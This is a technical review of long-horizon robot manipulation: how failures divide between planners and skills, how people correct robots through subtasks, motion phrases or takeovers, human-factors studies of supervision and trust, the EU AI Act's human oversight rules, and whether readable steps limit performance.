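Perfect skills raise success by 40 percentage points and a perfect planner raises it by 14, so the skills deserve attention first. Perfecting both would raise it by 81 points, 27 more than the two separate gains combined. Those 27 points appear only when both improve, so the failures can't be divided neatly between the planner and the skills.

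Counting the first error in each failed run gives another answer. At each step, the planner fails with probability 0.10, and the skill fails after a correct choice with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Planning is therefore the first error in 10/28, or 36%, of failed runs. These runs make up 29% of all runs, but a perfect planner would make fewer than half of them succeed, because in the others a skill would fail later. A count of first errors therefore shows where runs currently break down, but measuring how much a repair would gain requires a substitution.

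### Where independence fails

These calculations assume that a skill works equally well whatever came before it. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) describes a case where it doesn't. In simulation, a humanoid robot had to walk through a door and then go to an object. Its success rates on the separate tasks multiply to 89%, but it completed the sequence in 71% of runs. It got through the door in 85% of runs and then reached the object in 83% of those. Doors stood at different angles, so the robot came out facing different ways, sometimes with the object out of view. The real robot failed in a similar way in two trials of crouching and then sitting. After crouching, it faced a sofa and tried to sit on it instead of the chair.

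In other sequences, skills succeed almost as often as they do alone. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), a robot used three skills in a row to pick up and lift an object, with success rates of 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5%. Each rate was within three percentage points of the skill's average when it ran alone. This is better evidence than the fact that the three rates multiply to the overall rate of 85.8%. Each rate counts only the runs that reached that skill, so the product would match the overall rate whether or not the skills were independent.

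Replacing the planner can also change how well the skills work. In the Gemini Robotics 1.5 tests, the better planner reduced execution failures, even though more runs should have reached the point where execution could fail. Its instructions may have been easier for the VLA to carry out. A substitution test would attribute this whole improvement to the planner. That is the right answer for someone deciding whether to buy a better planner, but it explains little about why the first one did badly.

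Hard scenes also make step failures less independent. In a cluttered kitchen, the robot may be more likely both to choose the wrong object and to drop the right one. A robot that can retry a grasp may finish a task more often than the product of its steps' success rates predicts.

### From 80% to 19%, and part of the way back

The Peking University kitchen study mentioned in the first section followed this kind of diagnosis with repairs. Wang and colleagues wanted to know why their VLA's success fell from 80% on single skills to 19% when a planner combined them, measured over five simulated runs of each of 20 tasks.

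If each subtask has an independent 80% chance of success, the expected success rate averaged over the 20 tasks is 41%. Task length therefore explains much of the fall from 80% to 19%, but not all of it. By the same calculation, a 19% success rate would require a rate of about 64% for each subtask. In effect, one in five of the subtasks that the VLA should have completed failed for some other reason, such as a bad plan or a bad starting position.

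Of the 100 runs, 81 failed, and Wang and colleagues attributed each failure to the earliest error the robot did not recover from. A missed grasp that led to a failed placement counted as the cause, but if the robot recovered from the missed grasp and then misplaced the object, the cause was the placement. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examined each run three times and proposed candidate causes, which human reviewers checked against the video, the planner's log and the simulator's record of where everything was. When three reviewers worked separately on 30 of the runs, they all chose the same broad category for 26.

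The failures fell into three groups:

- **Task planning, 17 runs.** The planner chose the wrong target or lost track of what the robot had already done.
- **Navigation and positioning, 21 runs.** In many of these, the robot reached the right part of the kitchen but stopped where its arm could not do the next step well.
- **Manipulation, 43 runs.** The robot was in a suitable place but missed a grasp, dropped an object or put it down wrongly.

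The second group arises largely in the hand-over from one step to the next. A robot can complete the instruction "Go to the counter" and still end up in a state from which it cannot pick up the bread.

Wang and colleagues left the VLA unchanged and added four repairs in turn, each aimed at one of these groups.

| Added repair | What it does | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 19 |
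| Skill cards | Give the planner the order of steps from a similar demonstration | 25 |
| Visual memory | Lets the planner look up earlier camera images | 29 |
| Base adjustment | Checks the distance to the target and moves the robot if necessary | 40 |
| Gripper adjustment | Corrects the gripper's position before a grasp or placement | 47 |

Base adjustment brought the largest gain, although manipulation failures were the largest group. It was also the only single addition whose gain could not easily be explained by chance. Its central part is a precondition check on the distance to the target. If the target is within 75 cm, the arm can reach it; between 75 cm and 1 m, the robot shifts its base slightly; beyond 1 m, it plans a new position. Removing only this check from the full system reduced the number of successful runs from 47 to 36.

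The repairs also moved some failures to later stages. Of the 17 runs that had failed in planning, nine succeeded with the full system and six failed in manipulation. Of the 21 that had failed in navigation or positioning, 12 succeeded and six failed in manipulation. As a result, manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47, even though nine of the original 43 failed runs now succeeded. An engineer who looked only at the new totals might conclude that the repairs had made the robot worse at manipulation.

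The repairs also raised success from 18% to 49% on new kitchen layouts and object positions. On a second simulated benchmark, for which the VLA was retrained, success rose from 14% to 37%. A real two-armed mobile robot moved a storage box and served a meal in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 5 of 20 without the repairs.

The reviewers relied on readable steps to diagnose the failure, comparing the expected result of each subtask with what had happened. They also relied on the simulator's record of every object's exact position. In a real kitchen, reviewers would have the planner's log and the video, and they might not be able to tell whether the gripper had missed the bread or held it briefly and let it slip.

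## Correcting a robot through concepts, words or motion

The reviewers in the kitchen study diagnosed failures from recordings, after the failures had happened. A supervisor who spots an error during a run can still change the outcome. Suppose the robot is about to close the microwave while the bread is still on the counter. If the robot chooses its skills as ConceptTree does, the supervisor can set the concept "bread inside microwave" to 0. With a two-level policy, the supervisor can replace "close the microwave" with "put the bread in". Some robots also accept short motion phrases, such as "move left", and on almost any robot a person can take over the arm by remote control.

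| What the person changes | What must be true | When the change must come | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept value | The value is wrong, the rule that uses it is right, and the arm can carry out the skill that follows | Before the skill starts | One decision |
| The subtask | The low-level policy can do the new step from where the arm is now, and it follows the words | Before the wrong step changes the scene | Until the high-level policy chooses again |
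| A motion phrase | The low-level policy follows the phrase, and the person knows which way is "left" for the robot | While the arm is still on its way to the error | Until the person changes or withdraws it |
| The motion itself | The person has a controller, a good view and enough skill | Before the damaging contact or slip | While the person holds the controls |

Corrections near the top of the table take less effort but depend on more parts of the robot working. An edited concept value reaches the motors only through the decision rule, the chosen skill and the low-level policy. The edit can also come too late, because ConceptTree makes decisions only between skills. A value edited while the door is swinging shut has no effect until the arm has finished. A takeover bypasses all of these parts, so it also works on an end-to-end policy.

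None of the four changes prevents the same mistake next time unless someone uses the correction to retrain the robot.

### RT-H: a phrase for every movement

Two systems from 2024 established the use of words for both purposes, steering the robot now and training it for later. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, started from RT-2 and inserted a short phrase between the instruction and the motion, such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right". With z as the phrase, their policy is

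P(a, z | o, ℓ) = High(z | o, ℓ) × Low(a | o, ℓ, z)

A single network with 55 billion parameters computes both factors. The low-level factor still receives the image and the instruction, so the same phrase produces different movements in different scenes. For example, given "move arm left", the robot moved a packet of oatmeal above a bowl in one task and fitted a lid onto a jar in another.

A program generated the phrases, more than 2,500 in all, from 100,000 demonstrations. At each moment, it ignored small movements of the robot's arm, base and gripper, and named the rest in order of size. Belkhale and colleagues had found human labels unreliable, partly because people misjudged the direction of motion from the camera angle. A supervisor who watches a screen and says "move left" could make the same mistake.

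An operator corrects the robot by pressing a key and entering a phrase, which replaces the one the network chose. At regular intervals, the operator can keep the phrase, enter another or hand control back. The system can also display the network's own phrase, so the operator knows what the robot was about to do.

On eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, RT-H succeeded in 40% of trials by itself and RT-2 in 25%. When a person corrected the phrases, RT-H succeeded in nearly every trial. The low-level policy could therefore do most of these tasks given the right phrases, and bad phrases were the main cause of failure.

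The researchers then collected 30 successful corrected episodes for each task and trained RT-H on them in two ways. They also trained RT-2 on 30 episodes per task in which a person had taken over the arm. The table shows each policy's success rate in percent over 80 trials.

| Policy and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, corrected phrases only | 40 | 63 |
| RT-H, corrected phrases and the motions that followed | 40 | 49 |
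| RT-2, motions from takeovers | 25 | 13 |

Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the takeovers contained movements too unlike the original training data for RT-2 to learn from so few examples. When a person corrects a phrase instead, the robot's own policy still produces the motion, so the network only has to learn when to use a phrase it can already follow. The comparison favours phrases, but it is imperfect because the two policies started from different success rates and the experimenters did only one round of corrections.

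Training on corrections can also make a robot repeat a corrected action for too long. On the oatmeal task, the retrained RT-H did worse than before. It usually grasped the packet but then kept choosing "close gripper", probably because that phrase was too common in the corrections. The repeated phrase made the fault easy to find, and the researchers suggest adding "move arm up" as a follow-up correction.

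### Yell At Your Robot: speaking over the high-level policy

RT-H's operators could only describe simple movements. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) let people speak freely to a two-armed robot, with commands ranging from "pick up the sponge" to "use the sponge to open the bag wider".

To collect training data, operators said aloud what they were about to do and then steered the robot through it. They pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction. For the task of packing a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, operators gave 1,054 different commands. A low-level policy learned to turn commands into motion. A high-level policy learned to pick the next command every four seconds, based on recent camera images.

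When the robot made a mistake, the user said "stop" and then gave a correction. The correction went directly to the low-level policy, replacing the high-level policy's command. The system stored the correction with the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for the user's reaction time. Later training on these records changed only the high-level policy.

Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials per method and measured success at several stages of each task. The table shows each method's smallest and largest gains over the original policy across those stages, in percentage points.

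| Task | Person correcting live | After training, no person |
|---|---|---|
| Pack three items into a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Scoop three ingredients into a bag | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Clean sticky sweets off a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

The original policy never got all three items into the bag, but with live corrections it did so in between 25% and 50% of trials. The corrections contained only 4% to 11% as many labelled segments as the original data. They mainly led the high-level policy to use corrective commands that were in its original training data but that it had hardly ever issued. Afterwards, it issued commands to open the gripper wider before a second attempt at a grasp, or to wiggle an item that had caught on the bag.

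Live correction also works as the kind of substitution test described in the previous section, with a person replacing the planner. Correction was nearly sufficient for RT-H, which succeeded in almost every trial. The bag-packing robot still failed at least half of its trials with correction, and Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from a better low-level policy.

### Coaching π0.7 on an air fryer

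The success rates for both of these systems come from tasks that the robots had trained on. Belkhale and colleagues also showed examples of RT-H completing unfamiliar tasks, such as unstacking cups, with a few corrected phrases. In 2026, Ai and colleagues guided π0.7 with spoken steps through tasks for which they had collected no demonstrations. One task was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, scored with one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. However, when Ai and colleagues searched the training data, they found two episodes in which a robot had closed an air fryer, as well as some related recordings from a public dataset.

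They compared three conditions:

- **No coaching.** Told only to load the sweet potato into the air fryer, π0.7 made a few false starts and completed part of the task.
- **Live coaching.** A person gave one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The robot did much better, and better still with generated subgoal pictures. Its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6 made very little progress with coaching because they could not follow the steps well enough.
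- **Coaching turned into a high-level policy.** The team fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 on the coached episodes. It learned to choose the next step from the camera images, the task and the steps so far. With this policy in charge, the robot roughly matched its coached performance, both on the air fryer and on four other tasks.

The paper plots the coached and autonomous results as bars without printing their values, and it omits the uncoached robot from the chart. The evidence that coaching improves performance is therefore a description of an attempt rather than a measured success rate. The closest available figures are for π0.7 in general, which succeeds 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, and often more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks.

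In an interview reported in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, one of the researchers recalled a more dramatic result from an early air-fryer experiment, where success rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task. The figures compare two explanations rather than coaching with no coaching. If this result is typical, the robot may usually fail when a supervisor names the right step in the wrong words, and the supervisor will have no obvious way to tell whether the wording was bad or the robot lacks the skill.

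The third condition is the most useful for oversight, because the coach's instructions still guide the robot after the session ends and nobody has to steer the arm. But the training adds no new movements. If π0.7 could not pull out the fryer's basket, a high-level policy that output "pull out the basket" at the right moment would not help.

### Turning takeovers into training data

A takeover can supply the missing movement because it records what the motors should have done. Companies already rely on takeovers in commercial work. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence credits the earlier model π0.6 with "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

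The usual method for learning from takeovers is HG-DAgger. A person watches the robot, takes control whenever they see fit, and hands it back. Training then adjusts the policy to copy what the person did while in control. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) point out in *MILE* that this wastes information, because a person who watches without taking over is also judging the robot's behaviour.

They model the decision to step in. Imagine a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. Whether a person intervenes depends on what they expect the arm to do and on how bad the result would be, so they are less likely to bother if the jar is plastic. In the model, the chance of an intervention in situation s is

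P(intervene | s) = Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c)

averaged over the actions a that the person might take. Q(s, a) is how well things would turn out with the person's action, and Q̂(s) is how well the person expects them to turn out if the robot carries on. The constant c stands for the effort of intervening, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. With c = 2, an advantage of 3 would give an 84% chance of intervention, and an advantage of 1 would give 16%.

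Nobody can measure Q directly. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value. In that case, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log-probabilities:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s)

where π is the person's own policy. Training can then fit two networks together. One is the robot's new policy, which plays the part of π. The other is a "mental model" that represents what the person expects the robot to do. Half of the training loss measures how well the two networks predict when the person stepped in, and the other half measures how well the policy copies what the person did. Through the first half, the moments when the person did nothing also shape the policy.

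They tested this on a real arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole with very little clearance. The starting policy had learned from 120 demonstrations and could not do it. After four rounds of three runs each, with a person taking over by game controller when needed, the robot succeeded 80% of the time. HG-DAgger and two related methods made little progress with the same amount of data. One of those two was Intervention Weighted Regression, the method used when RT-2 fell from 25% to 13%, so that fall may be due as much to the learning method as to the takeovers.

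In a study with ten participants, MILE was also better at predicting when people would step in than an ordinary classifier or a baseline that always predicted they wouldn't. However, it considers only the current moment, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot will recover. It also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, and it treats not stepping in as approval even when the person is looking elsewhere.

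π0.7 uses takeovers in a simpler way. Ai and colleagues included human interventions in its training data alongside demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. Because the data carries labels for quality and mistakes, a recording can keep both the robot's error and the person's rescue without teaching the robot to repeat the error.

The team tested the labels on laundry folding by training on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations, or on all of them. Adding worse demonstrations kept improving the robot when the data was labelled, but could make it worse when it wasn't. The team did not measure how much the takeovers contributed, so the results support the labelling more than the use of takeovers. Shi and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by deleting the segment before each correction in their demonstrations, which is safer than leaving errors unlabelled but discards examples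 of errors.

### Failures that words cannot repair

Some errors can't be corrected with the phrases a robot has learned. RT-H's vocabulary covers the movement and rotation of the arm, the movement of the base, and the opening and closing of the gripper. It does not cover force, so the instruction is "close gripper" for both an egg and a can. Adding "gently" to the commands an operator can type would not be enough, because the program that wrote the phrases used only movement, and an arm pressing harder on a stuck lid hardly moves. The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* received camera images and joint positions, but no direct measurement of force. A command such as "press harder" could work on such a robot only if people had said it during demonstrations and the right pressure happened to go with a visible change. Taking control of the robot may help, but an operator who watches through a camera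 also has to guess how hard the gripper is squeezing.

A low-level policy that ignores its instructions causes a different problem. Several VLAs keep doing the familiar task when the instruction changes, so a supervisor might replace "close the microwave" with another subtask, see the new subtask on the display, and still watch the robot close the door. In a milder case, Belkhale and colleagues describe an operator asking for "move arm left" and the arm overshooting the bowl, which can make correcting the robot by phrase slower than steering the arm by hand.

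Correcting the robot with motion phrases instead of subtasks may avoid the problem. RT-H followed phrases that were unusual for the task, such as moving away from a jar it was supposed to close. Its training phrases described the recorded motion at every moment, which encouraged the network to rely on them, whereas a policy can often infer the subtask from the scene. The evidence for this flexibility is mostly a few illustrated examples. Before anyone depends on a particular robot, an engineer could test it by changing the subtask partway through a run and recording how often the arm changes course and how long it takes. A stop button should in any case act below the policy, so that it doesn't depend on how the network responds to words.

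The last kind of failure happens too fast for a verbal correction. A cup that slips off a 90 cm counter, for example, reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds. π0.7 executes up to half a second of motion before it computes the next chunk, which can take another 0.13 seconds, so a new subtask may take about 0.6 seconds to reach the motors. Before that, the supervisor has to notice the slip, decide what to do and say it. A takeover would almost certainly be too late as well.

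Whether a late correction helps depends on the object. A robot can still pick up bread that has landed on the counter, but no single command will undo a spill of nuts across the table. In Shi and colleagues' nut-pouring task, users therefore intervened before the pour, having the robot change the angle of its gripper or the position of the bag. This required them to anticipate the error, and a subtask such as "pour into the bag" gives more warning than "move arm forward", which describes a movement already under way. The system saved these early corrections too, so that the high-level policy could learn to give them itself before the next pour.

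## What human supervisors notice, understand and correct

Users had to anticipate a spill in the nut-pouring task to prevent it. The third premise of the argument for readable steps is that a display helps people anticipate such failures and respond well to them. Experiments on this premise measure three easily confused outcomes. Trust is how much a person believes in the robot or relies on it. Prediction is whether the person can tell what the robot will do next. Correction quality is whether the robot does better after the person steps in.

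Being able to predict a robot's actions better can give a supervisor good reason to trust it less. If the robot displays "close the microwave" while the bread is still on the counter, a supervisor who correctly expects the door to shut should trust the robot less. Even after noticing the mistake, the supervisor might take over the arm and knock the bread onto the floor.

### Trust and prediction

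An early manipulation experiment by Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), *A tale of two explanations*, measured people's trust in a robot and their ability to predict its actions, but not their ability to correct it. The robot opened medicine bottles, some with safety caps that it had to push or pinch. It chose each action by combining a planner that had learned the usual order of steps with a network that processed force readings from the gripper.

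The 150 participants, in five groups of 30, watched videos of one successful attempt and one failure. One group saw only the videos, and the other four each also saw a different display. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without a display and predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The table compares each display with video alone.

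| Display | Trust | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Planned steps, shown live | Higher | Higher |
| Gripper forces, shown live | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Steps and forces, shown live | Higher | Higher |
| Text summary after the attempt | No clear difference | Higher |

The text summary seems to have helped people predict the robot's behavior without making them trust it more. This contrast is uncertain because comparing many pairs of groups makes chance differences more likely. After a strict correction for all ten possible pairs, only the better predictions by the two groups that saw the planned steps would remain significant. Those better predictions are good evidence that seeing a robot's steps teaches people how it behaves.

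The trust ratings are harder to interpret as a benefit, because all five groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once. The display may have raised trust in a robot that was no more capable. The more convincing display also left out part of the process. On the bottle with the pinch cap, the force network alone did better than the planner alone, yet showing people the forces had no clear effect on their trust. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that foster the most trust may not contribute most to performance.

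Questionnaires can also miss changes in trust. In *Transparent Interaction Based Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, explanations raised people's ratings of their trust in a robot, and participants believed they could tell when to trust it. But in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), supervisors who had a second task to do while watching the robot could not identify their own changes in trust in a survey. The effect of the explanation also faded over repeated trials. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a rating scale with a measure of behaviour, such as how much people rely on the robot.

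Another way to improve people's predictions is to teach them the policy beforehand. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried this with 39 people and two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package while avoiding penalty squares. Everyone saw the same demonstrations, but the practice questions differed. One group predicted the robot's route, a second also explained its predictions, and a third received a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it.

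Neither explaining nor correcting errors produced significantly better predictions, either immediately or in a second test about a day later. Narayan suggests that both methods improved retention, because those two groups' scores rose between the tests while the control group's fell. However, these changes did not differ significantly between groups, and only 30 people took the second test, 8 to 12 per group. The study therefore doesn't establish a benefit, though it could have missed a real one. People who reasoned about the penalties and rewards of different squares generally predicted better than those who copied earlier routes, but they may have been better at the task anyway.

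### When people step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take control. Eight participants with remote-control experience each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. They saw two camera views but no display of subtasks, and could take over with a handheld controller. The experiment produced about 2,000 trajectories.

To measure progress, the researchers trained a separate network to estimate V*(s), the value of a situation s, which is higher when the robot is closer to success. Progress over the last k time steps is then

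V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

People tended to take over after this number had stayed near zero or turned negative. The quality of the robot's action at that instant was nearly the same whether or not they stepped in. These findings conflict with models such as MILE, which predict an intervention from the current moment alone.

Stalled progress only partly explains when people intervened. On held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress flagged 61% of the moments when people were in control, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. But people had intervened at only 17.5% of the moments the stalled-progress rule flagged. The instructions may also have affected the timing, since participants were told to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

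If people mostly react to stalls, they will be slow to catch a wrong step that the robot carries out smoothly, such as closing the microwave too early. A readable subtask should help most with these errors, but the experiment did not test one.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) offers limited evidence of how people respond when they can see a robot's plan. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnel maps. The screen showed the camera feed, a growing map and the robot's planned path. Participants could intervene once per map by placing a waypoint, a location for the robot to go to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

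In three of the maps, the robot got physically stuck, and human help generally improved exploration. In the fourth, it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this choice, and the robot explored more on its own than with human help on that map. Part of the reason is that the mistake came late, and anyone who had already intervened never saw it. Even so, showing people the plan on a screen may not be enough for them to spot a bad choice.

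The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover. The robot explored more after the intermediate and experienced participants intervened than it did alone, but any difference after novices intervened could be due to chance. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experienced participants' 6.8 and well above the intermediates' 4.2. These averages are rough because only 19 people gave ratings, but they suggest that a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether the correction will work.

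Most participants, especially novices, preferred a robot that asks for help. They would not have to judge when to step in, but the robot would have to detect when it needs help.

### Whether the correction helps

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured the quality of corrections by comparing the estimated value of each person's action with that of the action the robot would have taken. The person's action had the higher estimated value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The lowest figure is barely above the 50% expected from choosing between the two actions at random.

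A second measure compares n, the estimated number of steps to the goal after the chosen action a, with the number after the best action a*:

n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

Corrections scored 3.16 on average and people's demonstrations of the task scored 1.91, where 1 is the best possible score. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it was when the person took control.

These figures may understate people's skill, because the estimates come from a network that had learned its own way of doing each task. If the network grasps an object from the right and a person guides the gripper to the left, the person's action can score badly even though it would work. People were also steering an unfamiliar simulated arm through two camera views. Naming the next subtask would avoid the steering, but might not help someone who had chosen the wrong subtask. The researchers conclude that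 a robot should treat corrections as hints about what to try, rather than as actions to copy.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested whether 12 people could correct a robot better if it told them what it lacked. The robot, a real Franka arm carrying a mug, had to keep the mug upright and low over the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. It had to learn how much each of these four features mattered from demonstrations in which a person guided the arm by hand.

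Demonstrations can be ambiguous. If the mug passes close to the laptop, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Merker and colleagues express this by making the probability of a demonstration τ proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how closely they attended to it. If βᵢ is near zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstration equally well, so the robot cannot learn the person's preference.

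Each participant gave corrective demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed the motion it had learned, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two conditions, the demonstrations worsened it by 0.018 and 0.016.

Most of this advantage came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After the robot named a feature, the learning program gave that feature a higher β, on the assumption that the person had attended to it. When the researchers applied the same kind of weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, demonstrations given after the explanation made the behaviour slightly worse. The experiment therefore supports naming the missing feature as part of a teaching system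 that uses this weighting, but doesn't show that the demonstrations themselves improved.

The participants' reports are more relevant to diagnosis. After watching the robot's motion, participants often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. When the robot named the feature, nearly all of them said they had concentrated on it. This is some evidence that words help people find an error, and a supervisor of an end-to-end policy has only the motion to judge from.

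But Merker and colleagues also found that people became less consistent on the features the robot had not named. The robot always named the right feature in their experiment, but if a robot named the laptop when the real problem was its distance from a person, the explanation might draw attention away from the danger. The explanation did not reduce workload, and participants were split over which condition they preferred.

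### Plausible displays and divided attention

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. A display that is usually right makes this more likely. If it shows the correct step 99 times in 100, a supervisor who approves every step without looking will be right 99% of the time and will get little practice at spotting errors.

A display can also be consistent but wrong. If the robot wrongly perceives that the bread is inside the microwave, "close the microwave" is a sensible next step, and a supervisor who reads only the text won't notice the error. Reading the display therefore cannot replace looking at the scene.

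People can also fail to use information that would have warned them. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier work in which robots displayed their confidence in a task and people, especially novices, ignored it. A confidence score helps only if the supervisor knows what to do differently when it is low.

Watching several robots makes each of these problems worse. Suppose every step takes a robot 20 seconds, and a supervisor needs four seconds to read the subtask and compare it with the scene. One person could then check every step of five robots, with no time to spare. If one robot needed a one-minute takeover, the other four would each complete three steps unchecked. Alarms could show the supervisor where to look, but if the robots rarely fail, most alarms may be false, and checking each one takes time.

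This calculation is optimistic because it ignores the time people need to recall what each robot was doing. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that switching between tasks increases errors and delays. In the experiments described here, people dealt with one robot at a time, so the results probably overstate how well one person could supervise several robots.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares people supervising a structured manipulation policy with people supervising an end-to-end one. Edmonds and colleagues came closest, but they varied the display shown beside recordings of a single robot, and participants could not intervene. The evidence that readable structure improves human oversight of manipulation is therefore indirect.

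A direct test would need two policies with similar success rates on the same long tasks. Researchers would randomly assign each supervisor to one policy and introduce known errors, including smoothly executed ones such as closing the microwave too early. They would record how soon people noticed, whether they found the cause, and whether the robot finished the task after their correction. They would also count how often people interrupted a robot that was doing well.

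A third group could supervise the end-to-end policy with captions from a separate model. If that group did as well as the people with the structured policy, the benefit would come from having words on the screen. If it noticed errors equally well but corrected them less successfully, the structured policy's advantage would come from the control its steps give supervisors.

### The legal duty of human oversight

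Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. For products, this category broadly covers AI that serves a safety function, or is itself the product, where the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

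- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias;
- disregard or override the output, and bring the system to a safe stop.

The article does not require a robot to name its subtasks. A stop button provides one of these abilities for any policy, but the provider of an end-to-end robot would have to find another way to help people interpret what it is doing. The experiments above also suggest that people who are given the means to override a robot may not use them well.

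Article 14 does not apply directly to most robot arms, because they count as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the few articles that still apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 14 is not among them.

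The human oversight duty should return through the EU's Machinery Regulation. According to a commentary on the law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, to that regulation, and the new rules should apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* by the testing company Intertek.

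The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus* (2026), welcomed the change because manufacturers will no longer need two separate assessments. The trade union federation industriAll Europe objected that the Act's strictest safeguards will no longer automatically apply to machinery.

Medical devices with high-risk AI, such as surgical robots, remain under both the AI Act and medical device law. Article 14 will apply to them from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

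## What readable structure costs in performance and speed

The fourth premise of the argument for readable steps is that any loss in performance they cause is acceptable. A manufacturer can give people oversight of a robot in several ways, and will have little reason to choose readable steps if they make the robot worse at its job. The most serious objection is that even if readable steps help today's robots, they may become a handicap when robots are trained on a much larger scale.

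### Vedder's forecast

In November 2026, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, predicted that robot learning will repeat the history of language models. He invokes the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's conclusion that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The argument runs as follows:

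1. Since 2019, language models have improved mainly through scale, better data and new training objectives, and much less through new architectures.
2. Imitation alone left them unreliable. They guessed confidently when they didn't know an answer, then treated their own wrong answers as evidence.
3. Reinforcement learning fixed much of this. The model writes out its thinking, and training rewards the final answer without anyone marking the thinking.
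4. Robot learning is on the same path at an earlier stage, with less data. GPT-6 Astra can already control robots in basic tasks without further training.
5. People can't correct a robot by hand on every new task, so reinforcement learning will have to make robots reliable too. Vedder expects this to happen in conventional simulators that reproduce real scenes.

Astra had no training for the tasks in the Atomic Policy comparison, but according to Vedder its general training included recordings of remote-controlled robots.

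The prediction about simulators is the least certain. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that the company Figure trained a walking policy in simulation and moved it to a real robot unchanged, but that this works less well for many other tasks. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns real scenes into simulations and uses them to produce working policies. World Labs had just acquired the company behind the system, so it has an interest in the method's success.

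Vedder's argument is about training. To become an objection to readable steps, it needs the further premise that such steps limit what training can achieve. In one sense they must. A policy with readable steps is still a way of turning images and an instruction into motion, so it belongs to the larger set of all policies with the same inputs and memory. If J is a policy's success rate, then

max J(all policies) ≥ max J(policies with readable steps)

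This compares the best possible policies. In practice, a policy has to be learned from limited data, and restricting its structure can make a good one easier to find. The main disagreement is over whether this benefit disappears as data and computing power grow, and results from 2025 and 2026 can't settle it.

The premises about scale and human labour are strongest against structure that people write for each task, such as a PDDL domain or ConceptTree's list of 11 concepts for heating bread. They are weaker against subtasks that a network learns to generate. Language models kept writing out their reasoning as reinforcement learning was scaled up, and in HomeBody, Astra controls the robot by calling named skills. But learned subtasks also take human labour. For π0.5, Black and colleagues had people label the subtasks in all the multi-step robot recordings.

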